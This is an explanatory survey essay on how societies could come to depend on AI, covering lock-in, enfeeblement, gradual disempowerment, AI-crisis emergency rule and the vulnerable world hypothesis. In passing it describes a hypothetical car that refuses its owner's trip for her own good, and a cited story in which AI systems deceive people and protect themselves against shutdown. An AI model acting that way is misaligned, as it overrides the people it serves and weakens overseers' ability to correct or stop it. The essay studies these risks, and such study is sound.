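# Long-run dependence on AI systems and the capacity to govern it

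## What dependence on AI means and when it becomes a risk

Dependence on artificial intelligence (AI) is reliance on an AI system for a function that people could not take back in time, or without severe expense or disruption, if the system failed, its supplier withdrew it, or someone had to stop it. The function may be as small as finding a street or as large as balancing a national power grid. The subject is part of both AI safety and politics. Companies and governments are giving AI systems work that people used to do, and some writers fear that a society that hands over enough of it will lose the ability to change course. Others think this fear greatly underestimates how slowly institutions move and how strongly people resist. Both groups use terms such as "dependence" and "lock-in" loosely, so this section starts by defining them.

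### Use, reliance and dependence

A driver uses satellite navigation when she switches it on to check the traffic on a road she knows. She relies on it when she stops planning routes herself and follows its directions. She depends on it when she has no map, doesn't know the roads and has an appointment in twenty minutes, because she will miss the appointment if her phone dies.

If she had a free afternoon instead of twenty minutes, she could stop and ask the way, and not knowing it would matter very little. Dependence is always for some purpose and against some deadline. While the phone works, a driver who merely relies on it behaves exactly like one who depends on it, so dependence can't be measured by the number of users or the hours of use. It shows when the system stops working, or when somebody switches it off to find out.

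Clinicians use the word "dependence" differently. Some psychologists study compulsive chatbot use, in which a person cannot stop using the tool even though it interferes with the rest of their life. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists this as a disorder, and some researchers think that label is premature. Compulsive use is not discussed further here because it concerns the health of individuals, and a society could depend heavily on AI without having any compulsive users.

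Dependence can sit at four levels, and the navigation example stretches to all of them:

- **A person.** The driver is lost without her phone.
- **An organisation.** An ambulance service sends out crews with software that tracks their satellite positions. To take the job back it needs radios, maps, and dispatchers who have practised without the software.
- **A state.** A country's ports, police and telephone networks take their position and time signals from satellites that another government operates. Building a substitute would take years and a great deal of money.
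- **A civilisation.** Every country leans on the same systems, so no outsider with working equipment can come to help.

Dependence among individuals does not imply dependence in their organisation or society, or the reverse. Every dispatcher in the ambulance service may be able to read a map while the service itself is helpless, because it threw the maps away and cut the night shift. Millions of drivers may have forgotten the roads while taxi drivers and postal workers still know them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook survey of AI dangers, argue that individual losses do add up to a loss for society. They hold that satellite navigation has weakened people's spatial reasoning, and they expect AI help with writing, analysis and decisions to weaken those skills too. In their account, competition spreads the loss to society. Firms and public bodies automate decisions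 because their rivals do, and the staff who once exercised judgement on other people's behalf disappear. The mechanism is believable, but the navigation analogy cannot establish how much skill people lose, which has to be measured in experiments and field studies.

### Practical reversibility and lock-in

Practical reversibility is the ability to take back a delegated function, as distinct from the legal right to do so. Suppose an ambulance service's contract lets it cancel its dispatch software at ninety days' notice. If the experienced dispatchers have retired and nobody has run a shift by hand for six years, the service would struggle to dispatch ambulances without the software.

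Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make this distinction central to their answer to the familiar suggestion that people can always switch a computer off. This is often true, and they accept that it is an effective safeguard for a model running on known machines. But when essential services run through the system, an organisation may keep both its legal authority and its physical access to the off switch and still find the switch nearly unusable, because it has nothing to replace the system with. Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect whether people can intervene: whether they can locate the process, observe what it does, find someone with the authority to stop it, and isolate the relevant parts; how much depends on the system; and how much independent fallback capacity exists. They give no way to score these factors, so the list serves as a set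 of questions to ask about a particular deployment.

The same paper does not treat the loss of reversibility as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested changeover procedures make it easier to stop using an AI system.

Lock-in, a broader idea than dependence, is a state of affairs that has become very hard to change because costs, habits and institutions have formed around it. Dependence is one cause, but long contracts, professional training and custom can also produce it, even where people could do the job well without the technology. Some writers on AI use the term more narrowly, for values. Grey and Segerie, for instance, worry that AI systems trained on today's moral views could entrench those views and stop later generations from revising them.

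Lock-in is hard to avoid partly because of timing. In the Collingridge dilemma, which Grey and Segerie summarise, society can easily shape a technology while it is new but does not yet know what it will do. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in ordinary life that changing it is expensive and disruptive. Waiting for evidence therefore makes it harder to act cheaply, and there is no obvious reason AI policy would be an exception.

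### When dependence becomes a civilisational risk

Modern societies already depend on things that few of their members understand. Most people in a rich country could not grow their own food, set a broken leg or restart a power station. They live better than their ancestors largely because other people specialise in these things. Electricity is the clearest example. No reasonable person considers dependence on it a catastrophe, even though hospitals, water supply and telephones would be in trouble within hours or days without it.

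This is because the dependence comes with protections. Power cuts are usually local. Engineers know how to restart the grid, hospitals keep generators, neighbouring regions can send crews and sometimes electricity, and voters and regulators can discipline a company that performs badly. AI may strengthen such services by spotting faults earlier, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Anyone arguing that dependence on AI threatens civilisation therefore has to explain why such protections would fail. Most of that explanation rests on four conditions: breadth, correlated failure, loss of practical reversibility, and loss of influence over what the systems do.

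Breadth means that AI systems perform many essential functions at once. It matters because people usually cope with the failure of one service by using another. When telephones go down, for example, they drive to the next town. If the same kind of system runs dispatch, payments, hospital scheduling and repair crews' work orders, the service and its substitutes fail at the same time.

Failures are correlated when they tend to happen at the same time, and Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways this happens. In a common-mode failure, several services break because they share a weakness, such as a flaw in the one model they all use. In a cascade, the failure of one service brings down another. For example, a power failure can disrupt communications, which support logistics, finance and emergency response. A cascade can also prolong itself, since a communications failure delays the repairs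 that would end it. They cite Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), who used a mathematical model to show that networks which depend on one another can be more fragile together than each is alone. Applying that result to a real country requires evidence about which services depend on which, and several services failing on the same day does not by itself prove a cascade. Either way, counting backups is not enough, because five backups that share one data centre can all fail when it does.

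An interruption lasts longer when a society can no longer practically reverse its dependence on AI. If it still has the people, records and spare equipment, it can operate at a reduced level and rebuild. If it has let them go, it must first recreate them during the emergency in which it needs them.

A society can depend completely on a technology and still control it. People cannot do without electricity, but they still decide what it costs, where the lines run and which plants close. The same might be true of AI. But a society might also lose control while every AI system runs perfectly, if officials and managers no longer set the aims and merely approve what the systems produce. Sienicki and Sienicki call the extreme case permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it, possibly while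 living in comfort.

The four conditions therefore describe two different dangers. Where dependence is broad and hard to reverse, correlated failure could cause collapse if the systems stop working, while loss of influence could leave people disempowered even if the systems keep working. Measures against collapse, such as spare capacity, only partly protect against disempowerment. Delegation does not by itself lead to either outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step, from handing over authority to losing influence to losing the means of restoring it, needs its own evidence. They add that a society's failure to recover within some period does not prove that it never will. Much of the writing on the subject does not meet this demanding standard.

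### Governance capacity

Governance capacity largely determines whether dependence reaches that point. It is the ability of public institutions to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do, enforce the decision, and correct mistakes, all in time to matter. Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar sequence for stopping a dangerous system: detect, understand, decide, intervene. Public institutions also need to correct mistakes because their first answer is often wrong.

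The ambulance service shows how the steps depend on one another. Suppose the dispatch software begins sending crews late to one poor district. Somebody has to notice, which requires figures by district and a person who looks at them. Somebody has to understand whether the cause is the software, the traffic or a shortage of crews. The health authority must choose a remedy and make the supplier carry it out. If the remedy slows ambulances everywhere else, the authority has to find that out and change it. Strength at one step does not make up for a gap at another, so an authority with excellent statistics still cannot correct the delays if it has no power over its supplier.

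The steps need not happen in order. An automatic limit can halt a system before anyone understands the fault, and for fast-moving failures that may be the only intervention that comes in time.

Dependence weakens this chain at the understanding stage when the people who knew how the work was done have left, and at the enforcement stage when the authority relies on the system too heavily to carry out its threat to switch it off. A less obvious problem is that governments can also delegate noticing and understanding to AI. A regulator that uses AI to monitor AI may see far more than its staff could unaided, but it may also come to depend on the technology it is supposed to govern.

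### From Erewhon to enfeeblement

The worry is much older than computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter in a New Zealand newspaper suggesting that machines were evolving and might one day replace humans as the dominant species. He developed the idea in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about an imaginary society that had destroyed most of its machines in a revolution long before. It is uncertain how seriously Butler meant this. He said the chapters were not an attack on Darwin and hinted that they parodied the misuse of analogy. The Erewhonians destroyed their machines while they could still manage without them, an option that people in later versions of the story mostly lack.

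E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) describes a humanity that lives underground in separate cells and depends on one worldwide Machine for air, light, food, beds and conversation. Each technician knows his own part of the Machine, but nobody "understood the monster as a whole." When the authorities abolish respirators, which people need to visit the surface, almost no one objects. Later the music acquires strange gasps and the bathwater smells, and people complain, get used to it and forget. The committee in charge of repairs forwards complaints to a Central Committee, which does not accept them from individuals. When the beds fail all over the world, the repair committee admits that the repair system itself needs mending. There is talk of "provisional dictatorship," and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works.

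Forster's story shows clearly how dependence becomes a risk. People notice the Machine's faults for a while, but every later step of governance fails. By general consent, they give up the fallback years before anyone needs it. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that this would happen, and its single Machine makes collapse easier than it would be in a world of competing suppliers.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a later version of the argument from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American serial bomber. He claims that humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence" on machines that it could no longer realistically refuse their decisions, even if the machines never seized power and people never surrendered it. By then, he argues, switching the machines off would amount to suicide.

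Researchers on AI risk now usually call the problem enfeeblement. Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work. Enfeeblement is deskilling across a whole society, to the point where people can no longer run or correct that society themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the danger in *Human Compatible* (2019), picturing humans as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines." *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gave enfeeblement its own entry in a classification of risks. The entry covers physical and mental weakness, but the most serious risk it describes is that institutions whose judgement has declined might mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. ARCHES recommends tracking literacy, numeracy, attention span and similar measures to detect any decline. Grey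 and Segerie add a feedback loop, in which people delegate more as their skills weaken, which weakens their skills further.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks this emphasis on knowledge misses the deeper loss, an erosion of the capacity to care about things and act on that care. Much of his argument concerns meaning in individual lives, but one part applies directly to institutions. He argues that if AI systems handled all the coordination, skills such as requesting, promising, repairing breakdowns and holding one another to account could decline. Public bodies need these skills to correct their mistakes.

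Writers who share most of these concepts still expect very different futures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could gradually lose their influence as the economy, culture and the state come to need them less. Others fear a sudden change, in which a crisis involving AI leads a government to declare a state of emergency, take exceptional powers and keep them. Still others expect public resistance, slow adoption and institutional adaptation to prevent both outcomes.

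## The case that societies will drift into dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and five co-authors published in January 2025, describes how a catastrophe could happen without any AI system seizing power. In their scenario, AI improves incrementally, companies and governments adopt it because it works, and people gradually lose influence over the institutions they live under. They argue that this loss could become global and permanent, and could end in human extinction. They add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

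### The six claims

Their argument runs in this order:

1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, which they influence and which shape their future in turn. These systems serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them serving people: deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human work and thought.
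3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them go wrong together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

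The whole sequence assumes that AI will keep getting more capable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises that assumption in this and similar scenarios.

AI researchers normally call a single model "aligned" when it does what people want. Kulveit and his co-authors apply the word to whole institutions. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate efforts to steer an institution, such as voting out a mayor, boycotting a shop or suing a ministry. Implicit alignment comes from the institution's need for people. A mayor needs nurses, street cleaners and police officers to come to work, and residents who earn enough to tax, so she has reason to keep schools and clinics open even if she doesn't care about children or the sick. The paper suggests that people overlook implicit alignment because they have never seen a society without it.

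Being needed for their work protects people less dependably than this example suggests. Slave plantations relied completely on human labour and treated the labourers abominably. People are protected only if they can withhold their work, and governments and employers have often found ways to stop them. The argument is therefore most persuasive about societies where workers, taxpayers and soldiers can refuse, because those are the societies with something to lose when refusal stops mattering.

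### How the economy would stop needing people

The economic mechanism starts with competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) compares a company that declines to adopt AI with a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms while its rivals use industrial ones. A manager may prefer to keep her staff, but if a rival automates and charges a third less, she has to automate too or close, and the staff lose their jobs either way.

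Earlier machines usually took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI to be different because it may compete with people across almost all mental work, including whatever new jobs appear. AI labour is also easy to copy. Each human tax lawyer takes years to train, but a company with one good AI tax lawyer can run a thousand more as soon as it can pay for the computing power.

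Grey and Segerie explain that human wages could fall if the supply of AI workers grows faster than the supply of factories and other physical capital, because each extra worker would then add less to output. They cite a 2025 estimate by Barnett of roughly a 33 per cent chance that human wages drop below subsistence within 20 years, and 67 per cent within a century. The estimate comes from economic modelling and depends heavily on how completely AI can substitute for people, which nobody knows.

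Training may decline before AI can do the job well. A student who expects machines to read X-rays by the time she qualifies has a reason not to spend a decade learning radiology, and a hospital that expects the same has a reason not to fund her place. If enough people act on the forecast, the hospital will eventually have few radiologists to hire and will need the machines even if they are worse than expected. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) raises particular concern about junior posts, where people acquire the judgement they need for senior ones. Employers see the saving at once, while the gap in expertise takes years to show. The same paper finds that AI-generated software is still uneven and still needs people to verify and maintain it. Firms that stop training juniors now are therefore reducing the future supply of people who can catch errors, even though errors are still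 common.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that dependence can reinforce itself, because once AI-managed businesses set the pace, a company needs more AI just to keep up with its suppliers and customers. For instance, an insurer whose customers use AI to write claims may receive five times as many and have no practical way to read them without AI of its own. Courts and tax offices face much less competition, so this part of the argument applies to them only indirectly. Their pressure to automate comes mostly from tight budgets and long queues.

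### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks though they may live as well as before or better, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need to live.

A hypothetical example shows how a society could pass from relative to absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people direct the spending of 90. Automation then raises output to 1,000 units, while the share that people direct falls to 20 per cent. They now direct 200 units, more than twice as much as before, so most of them would probably vote for the government that oversaw the change. AI-run businesses and agencies direct the other 800. If people's share later drops to 5 per cent of the same output, they direct 50 units and are poorer than when they started. They must also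 bid for land, water and electricity against AI-run organisations that together have nineteen times their budget.

On this argument, people are most able to change course during the comfortable years, when they have the least reason to do so.

### Culture and the state

Until recently, culture, meaning the beliefs, stories and customs that people pass on to one another, needed human minds to survive. Movements that ruined their followers tended to die out, which set a rough limit on how harmful a popular idea could become. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with readers. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that as these systems do more of the creating and selecting, ideas could spread without doing their human audience any good. More capable AI would be better at finding addictive formats, and companies already have an incentive to use them. *An Overview of Catastrophic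 AI Risks* notes that streaming and social media services that refuse to use such formats lose influence to services that do.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) builds on this part of the thesis and argues that the trouble starts in culture. Culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state, so distorted culture leads to bad politics, bad politics to bad regulation, and bad regulation to faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. The paper claims that social media algorithms have already shown this by radicalising political debate and shifting elections. It supports that sweeping claim with one citation from 2014, and researchers still disagree about how much recommendation algorithms change people's politics. The feedback loop is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence from social media does not yet confirm it.

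AI could have such effects even while working with people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that unaided people will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. The study examines cases where an assistant leaves users with a distorted view of their circumstances, or with judgements or actions that don't reflect their own values. If human-AI teams produce work that departs from what people on their own would value, but still win because they are faster, a growing share of important work could drift from human values while people remain in every job. This link to gradual disempowerment is an argument about what may follow, which observing today's chatbot users cannot settle.

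The state needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. Troops may disobey a president's order to fire on a crowd, and a clerk may not go along with a minister who wants to bury a report. But taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, automated weapons and surveillance could replace many soldiers and police, and software could replace the clerk. Kulveit and his co-authors think that such a state would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Oil-rich states offer a partial precedent. The state might also use AI to influence what its citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

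International rivalry makes military dependence on AI difficult for any one country to undo. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a government that took AI out of its armed forces would be outmatched by governments that had kept it. A military can become dependent without anyone planning it. The paper describes a series of small, sensible-looking decisions, each of which saves time or money.

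### Why one system may not correct another

People routinely use one part of society to fix problems in another. For example, when factories poisoned rivers, newspapers reported it and voters made governments intervene. So an obvious answer to the economic part of the argument is that the state will tax AI companies and share out the money.

Kulveit and his co-authors use redistribution as an example of how a correction can move the problem somewhere else. Suppose wages collapse and the government pays every adult a generous income from a tax on AI profits. The policy works in that nobody goes hungry. But families now depend on the state for their whole livelihood, while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. They cannot gain leverage by threatening to strike or emigrate, because losing their work would barely reduce tax revenue. They still have the vote, but its value depends on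 whether officials continue to respect it and whether citizens can still find out what the government is doing. If AI has also weakened independent culture, the protection that redistribution was supposed to provide rests on the vote alone.

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that a population must work to keep its political influence. Most do no paid work and many live largely on state payments, yet politicians work hard to win their votes. Defenders of the drift thesis can reply that pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and that the state depends on those workers. This weakens the precedent but doesn't make it worthless, because voting has long protected people with little economic leverage.

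### An agency that delegates five times

A hypothetical public agency that decides claims for disability benefits illustrates the argument. It has 200 caseworkers who each decide 20 claims a week, or 4,000 in total. It also has 30 appeals officers, who decide disputed claims afresh from the original documents.

1. The agency buys an AI system to summarise medical files and draft letters. This saves every caseworker an hour a day. If the system fails, they write their own letters the next morning.
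2. The system begins to approve straightforward claims. The wait for a decision drops from ten weeks to two, which matters a great deal to people with no income. New caseworkers used to learn the job on those claims. Taking the work back would mean a few bad months of overtime.
3. The system starts to recommend decisions on difficult claims, and caseworkers review and sign them. Its recommendations prove more accurate than the caseworkers' earlier decisions. As people retire, the agency leaves 140 posts empty and spends the savings on home care. To go back now, it would have to recruit and spend eighteen months training people.
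4. The agency lets the system maintain its case records and its guidance on applying the law, and retires an old database and a manual that was always out of date. Going back would now also require new records and a new manual. It would be slow and expensive, but the appeals officers still know how to decide a claim from the documents and could teach others.
5. The system takes over appeals. It finds more mistakes than the officers did and answers in hours. The agency moves the officers to other departments, where most of them soon leave.

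Three years later, a court rules that the system has misread the law on illnesses that come and go, and orders the agency to stop using it. Quick decisions have meanwhile encouraged more people to apply, and the agency now receives 6,000 claims a week. At the rate caseworkers used to decide claims, it needs 300 of them. It has 60, most of whom have only ever reviewed the system's recommendations. Even if they worked as fast as their predecessors, they would decide 1,200 claims a week, and the backlog would grow by 4,800. Nobody is left to train the 240 caseworkers it would have to hire. The agency asks the court to let it keep using the system while the supplier tries to repair it, and the judge, who doesn't want to stop payments to disabled people, agrees.

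The agency's decisions were reasonable, but Grey and Segerie observe that such delegations can each be rational in isolation and together make reversal practically impossible. The agency compared each proposal with the arrangement it had at the time, and by the fifth it was choosing between a fast appeals system and thirty salaries. No one was responsible for checking whether those thirty people were the last who could rebuild the service. Testing the AI model would not have revealed this danger, which lay in staffing, records and incentives. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point more generally, proposing to assess AI systems together with the people, institutions, infrastructure and incentives around them.

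An invented case can show only that drift is possible. A trade union, an auditor or a nervous minister might have objected to the fifth step, and keeping the appeals officers would have cost little. The drift argument holds only if such objections fail often, across many institutions, which is much harder to show.

### Deciding for oneself as a mistake

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people might knowingly give up control over their own lives, whereas the agency lost a capacity unintentionally. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of human tasks independently, and supposes that it acts in humanity's best interests. He then asks what happens to autonomy, the capacity to determine the course of one's own life.

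His argument rests on four assumptions. The first is that people have free will and that no reward can compensate them for losing their autonomy. The second is that AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks. The third is that, as it does, people will hand it more decisions, until choosing for themselves seems illogical because it only produces worse results. The fourth is that once machines make the important decisions, institutions will come to prefer those decisions and resist human ones.

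Krook's best example is driving. He cites a study of insurance claims in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Given such a gap, some people already ask whether humans have a duty to stop driving. Krook imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining and the roads are dangerous. The car may well be right about the roads. If similar systems are right about her career, her diet and her boyfriend, he sees no obvious point at which she should stop deferring to them.

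Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone who supposedly can't manage her own affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for 13 years while she toured the world and performed complicated shows. Krook uses her case to show how disempowering it is to have someone else run one's life, even for one's own good. The case also shows that people outside such an arrangement can help end it, since Spears could address a judge and her fans could campaign for her. If all of humanity lived under a conservatorship, nobody would be outside it to help.

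Krook's argument contains a tension. If no reward can make up for lost autonomy, it is never illogical to keep deciding for oneself, however bad the results. And an AGI that acted in people's best interests would have to count their autonomy among those interests, so it would presumably refuse to become their guardian. The argument is stronger as a prediction about how people will judge one another. If a patient dies after a doctor overrules the machine, she may lose her licence, whereas following it would have counted as good practice. After enough of these cases, relying on one's own judgement will seem reckless even to people who value it.

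*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* focuses more on what people stop learning. Its version of the enfeeblement argument assumes that society provides for everyone who loses work. In this scenario, problems move faster and become more complicated, people hand more of them to AI for convenience, and soon only more AI can handle the resulting complexity. People then have little reason to acquire knowledge or skills, and they become enfeebled even if they live well.

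A short story in the same paper illustrates how this might happen. People first let AI draft their emails, then companies automate whole departments, and business becomes too fast for anyone to follow. People spend more time with AI companions, which never require compromise, and lose some of the social skills they would need to act together. Some come to believe that AI systems deserve rights, which makes switching them off politically difficult too. In the story, competition also favours AI systems that deceive people and protect themselves. Enfeeblement does not require such systems, because people who cannot run a water system themselves would depend on the AI that runs it even if it did everything they asked.

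The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that people learn mainly because they have to. People still study chess, though computers have beaten the best players for decades. But the skills a society would miss are ones like water treatment, which few people take up as a hobby.

### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

Many critics think this argument conflicts with the capabilities it assumes AI will have. If the systems are brilliant and honest, they could warn people about the drift and help them stop it. Such an adviser would have told the benefits agency that it was about to lose its last trainers. Some critics expect powerful people to be too shrewd to surrender their power. On this view, they will insist on explicit control of their organisations and on AI that is honest with them, and voters and courts can deal with any organisations that still go astray.

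*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Aligned AI might manage complicated problems much better and increase people's effective control over their situation, so refusing to hand decisions over could be a serious mistake. The paper also asks whether people could respond to the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, in contrast to an AI takeover or AI-enabled coup, where the signs might become clear only when it was too late to act.

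Defenders of the thesis reply that knowing about a problem is different from solving it. Scientists have told governments about climate change in great detail for decades, but governments still have not done enough together. Each company's honest adviser may tell it that everyone would be better off automating more slowly, but still advise it to automate because its competitors will. Defenders also doubt that ordinary people will have the best advisers. A government is unlikely to let its citizens use AI that could organise a coup or even a very effective protest, and it will probably keep the most capable models for itself. By the time an AI system is good enough to help an ordinary person outmanoeuvre a large institution, it may also be good enough for that institution to do without her.

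These replies are stronger for some cases than for others. The benefits agency drifted mostly through inattention, and good advice could well have saved it. Good advice does much less for a company that sees the problem but cannot afford to act alone. The climate comparison doesn't settle even that case, because governments did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI might also make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor. The defenders need to explain why it would speed up competition much more than cooperation.

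Handing control to aligned AI would be much less risky as long as people kept what Sienicki and Sienicki call practical options for contesting or replacing the systems.

A related dispute concerns corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argues that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility, as he defines it, would solve. He is replying to a claim that current technical plans are necessary but insufficient, because nobody knows what to do once they succeed. Corrigible systems would help the benefits agency's supplier fix the misreading of the law. But corrigibility alone would not give the agency enough trained people to run the service during the repair, or give claimants any say in what the agency asked the system to do.

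### Would owners keep control?

People influence the economy by owning things as well as by working. Shareholders could still receive profits and appoint directors if their companies had no employees left. If everyone held a share of the AI economy, perhaps through an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, people could lose their jobs and still be in charge. Governments could also tax the AI companies on behalf of everyone else. Ownership without work is realistic, since families have lived on rents and dividends for generations without running anything.

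The most immediate difficulty is that many people own very little. A fund also helps only if it holds the right companies, and during disruptive technological change the gains might go to privately held firms or to firms that do not yet exist. More fundamentally, a share is a legal claim that has value because courts and police will enforce it. Owners who contribute nothing else would depend on the state's continued willingness to protect them, which the drift argument predicts could weaken. The families who lived on dividends had governments that needed their taxes and support.

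Owners would also have to understand what they owned. A shareholder might own part of a company whose AI managers make thousands of decisions an hour, mostly in dealings with other companies' AI managers. She can vote to replace them, but the only candidates are other AI systems, and she needs an AI adviser to compare them. Her position could still be secure if the adviser is honest and she can check its work in some other way. Otherwise, she has lost most of her practical ability to control the company, even though she still has the legal right.

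If the objection succeeds, it may save a small group of owners and leave everybody else without influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* places the greater danger roughly there, and puts the outcomes it discusses at about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That ratio is one critic's guess, and there is no record of comparable cases to test it against. Defenders answer that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment require neither misaligned AI nor a human clique that ends up in charge. Rule by a clique and gradual drift might feel much the same to a person who owns no shares, but they call for different defences, because laws and elections can restrain a powerful clique, while with drift there is no particular person to restrain.

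## The case that an AI crisis will bring emergency rule

Gradual drift gives people years to object, but other writers fear a loss of control that could happen within weeks. In their scenario, something goes badly wrong with AI, frightened citizens want it stopped, and the government declares a state of emergency, a legal condition that gives the executive extra powers and lifts some of the ordinary limits on it. The government uses AI to enforce its orders and keeps the powers after the danger has passed. Most of these writers defend only part of that sequence, so this section sets out all of it and what each part requires.

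### The five links

1. An AI-related shock does serious and visible harm. It has to dominate politics for a while, and people have to blame AI for it. A market crash that economists trace to trading software two years later would not do.
2. The public demands fast action. People have to fear the danger more than they fear their own government, and think that ordinary lawmaking is too slow.
3. The executive gets emergency powers. Either the law already allows this, or legislators and judges go along with it.
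4. AI lets a few people enforce the orders. It has to replace many of the officials, police and soldiers who might refuse, and it has to be in service already or quick to install.
5. The powers outlast the shock. Either the danger seems to continue, or the people who hold the powers are able to keep them without that excuse.

Any of these links can break. Suppose that, after a shock, each of the other four links has an even chance of following from the one before. Only one shock in sixteen would then end in lasting emergency rule, but a country that went through ten such shocks would have a 48 per cent chance of ending up there if the shocks were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a second emergency decree would be harder to issue if a court had struck down the first, and easier if parliament had renewed it. The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument can look far-fetched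 for any one crisis and still deserve attention over several decades.

A large cyberattack is one shock that could lead to emergency rule. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes such an attack, as an illustration rather than a forecast. Hackers working with a rogue state attack another country's financial system with a virus that adapts as it spreads. Because many services run on similar language models with similar weaknesses, the virus moves from banks into commerce, healthcare and defence. Tens of millions of people lose access to their money, and panic and unrest follow.

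There is less evidence about public demand. An essay in the winter 2025 issue of New Humanist, a British magazine, cites YouGov polls in which the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. In 2024, 39 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Yet the essay notes that hardly anyone has protested about it. Telling a pollster that one is worried takes little effort, and these figures can't show what people would let their government do after a real disaster.

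### What dependence adds

Suppose investigators find that attackers have tampered with a model that banks, pharmacies and power companies all use. In a country that can manage without the model, the government orders everyone to switch it off. People queue at bank counters for two weeks, and pharmacists place their orders by phone. The shutdown order is simple, and the government can withdraw it once the supplier has repaired the model.

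In a country that depends on the model, switching it off would stop wage payments and medicine supplies, so the government has to leave the compromised model running and control what happens around it. The government decides which companies may use the model and for what, puts officials in the supplier's data centres, restricts internet traffic and rations whatever runs short. These measures give it broad powers over many people, and it has a reason to keep those powers until the country has built a substitute for the model, which may take years.

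Dependence also makes the original failure larger. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) warns that if the major AI providers failed at the same time, dependent systems could collapse worldwide, from banking to healthcare to food distribution. Dependence also leaves fewer people in a position to refuse an order. When the benefits agency gave up its thirty appeals officers to save money, it lost people who might have refused an instruction to stop paying known protesters.

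However, if the shock is a failure of AI, the systems the government would need for enforcement may have failed too. A ministry that can't pay its staff would struggle to run a surveillance state. The argument is stronger when the shock is an attack carried out with AI, or a failure that cripples civilian services but leaves police and army systems working.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whether some technology might make emergency powers necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back, because a technology cannot be uninvented. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

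Bostrom's main example supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Physicists couldn't keep the simpler method secret for long, because others would discover it independently. Banning glass and batteries would at first be politically hopeless, but he thinks governments could probably find the will after nuclear explosions in a few cities. They might confiscate window panes, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

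The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three features:

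- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

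The Next Web (2019) lists four solutions that Bostrom considers: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. In a passage reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, he concludes that there is a reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, though other considerations could outweigh it.

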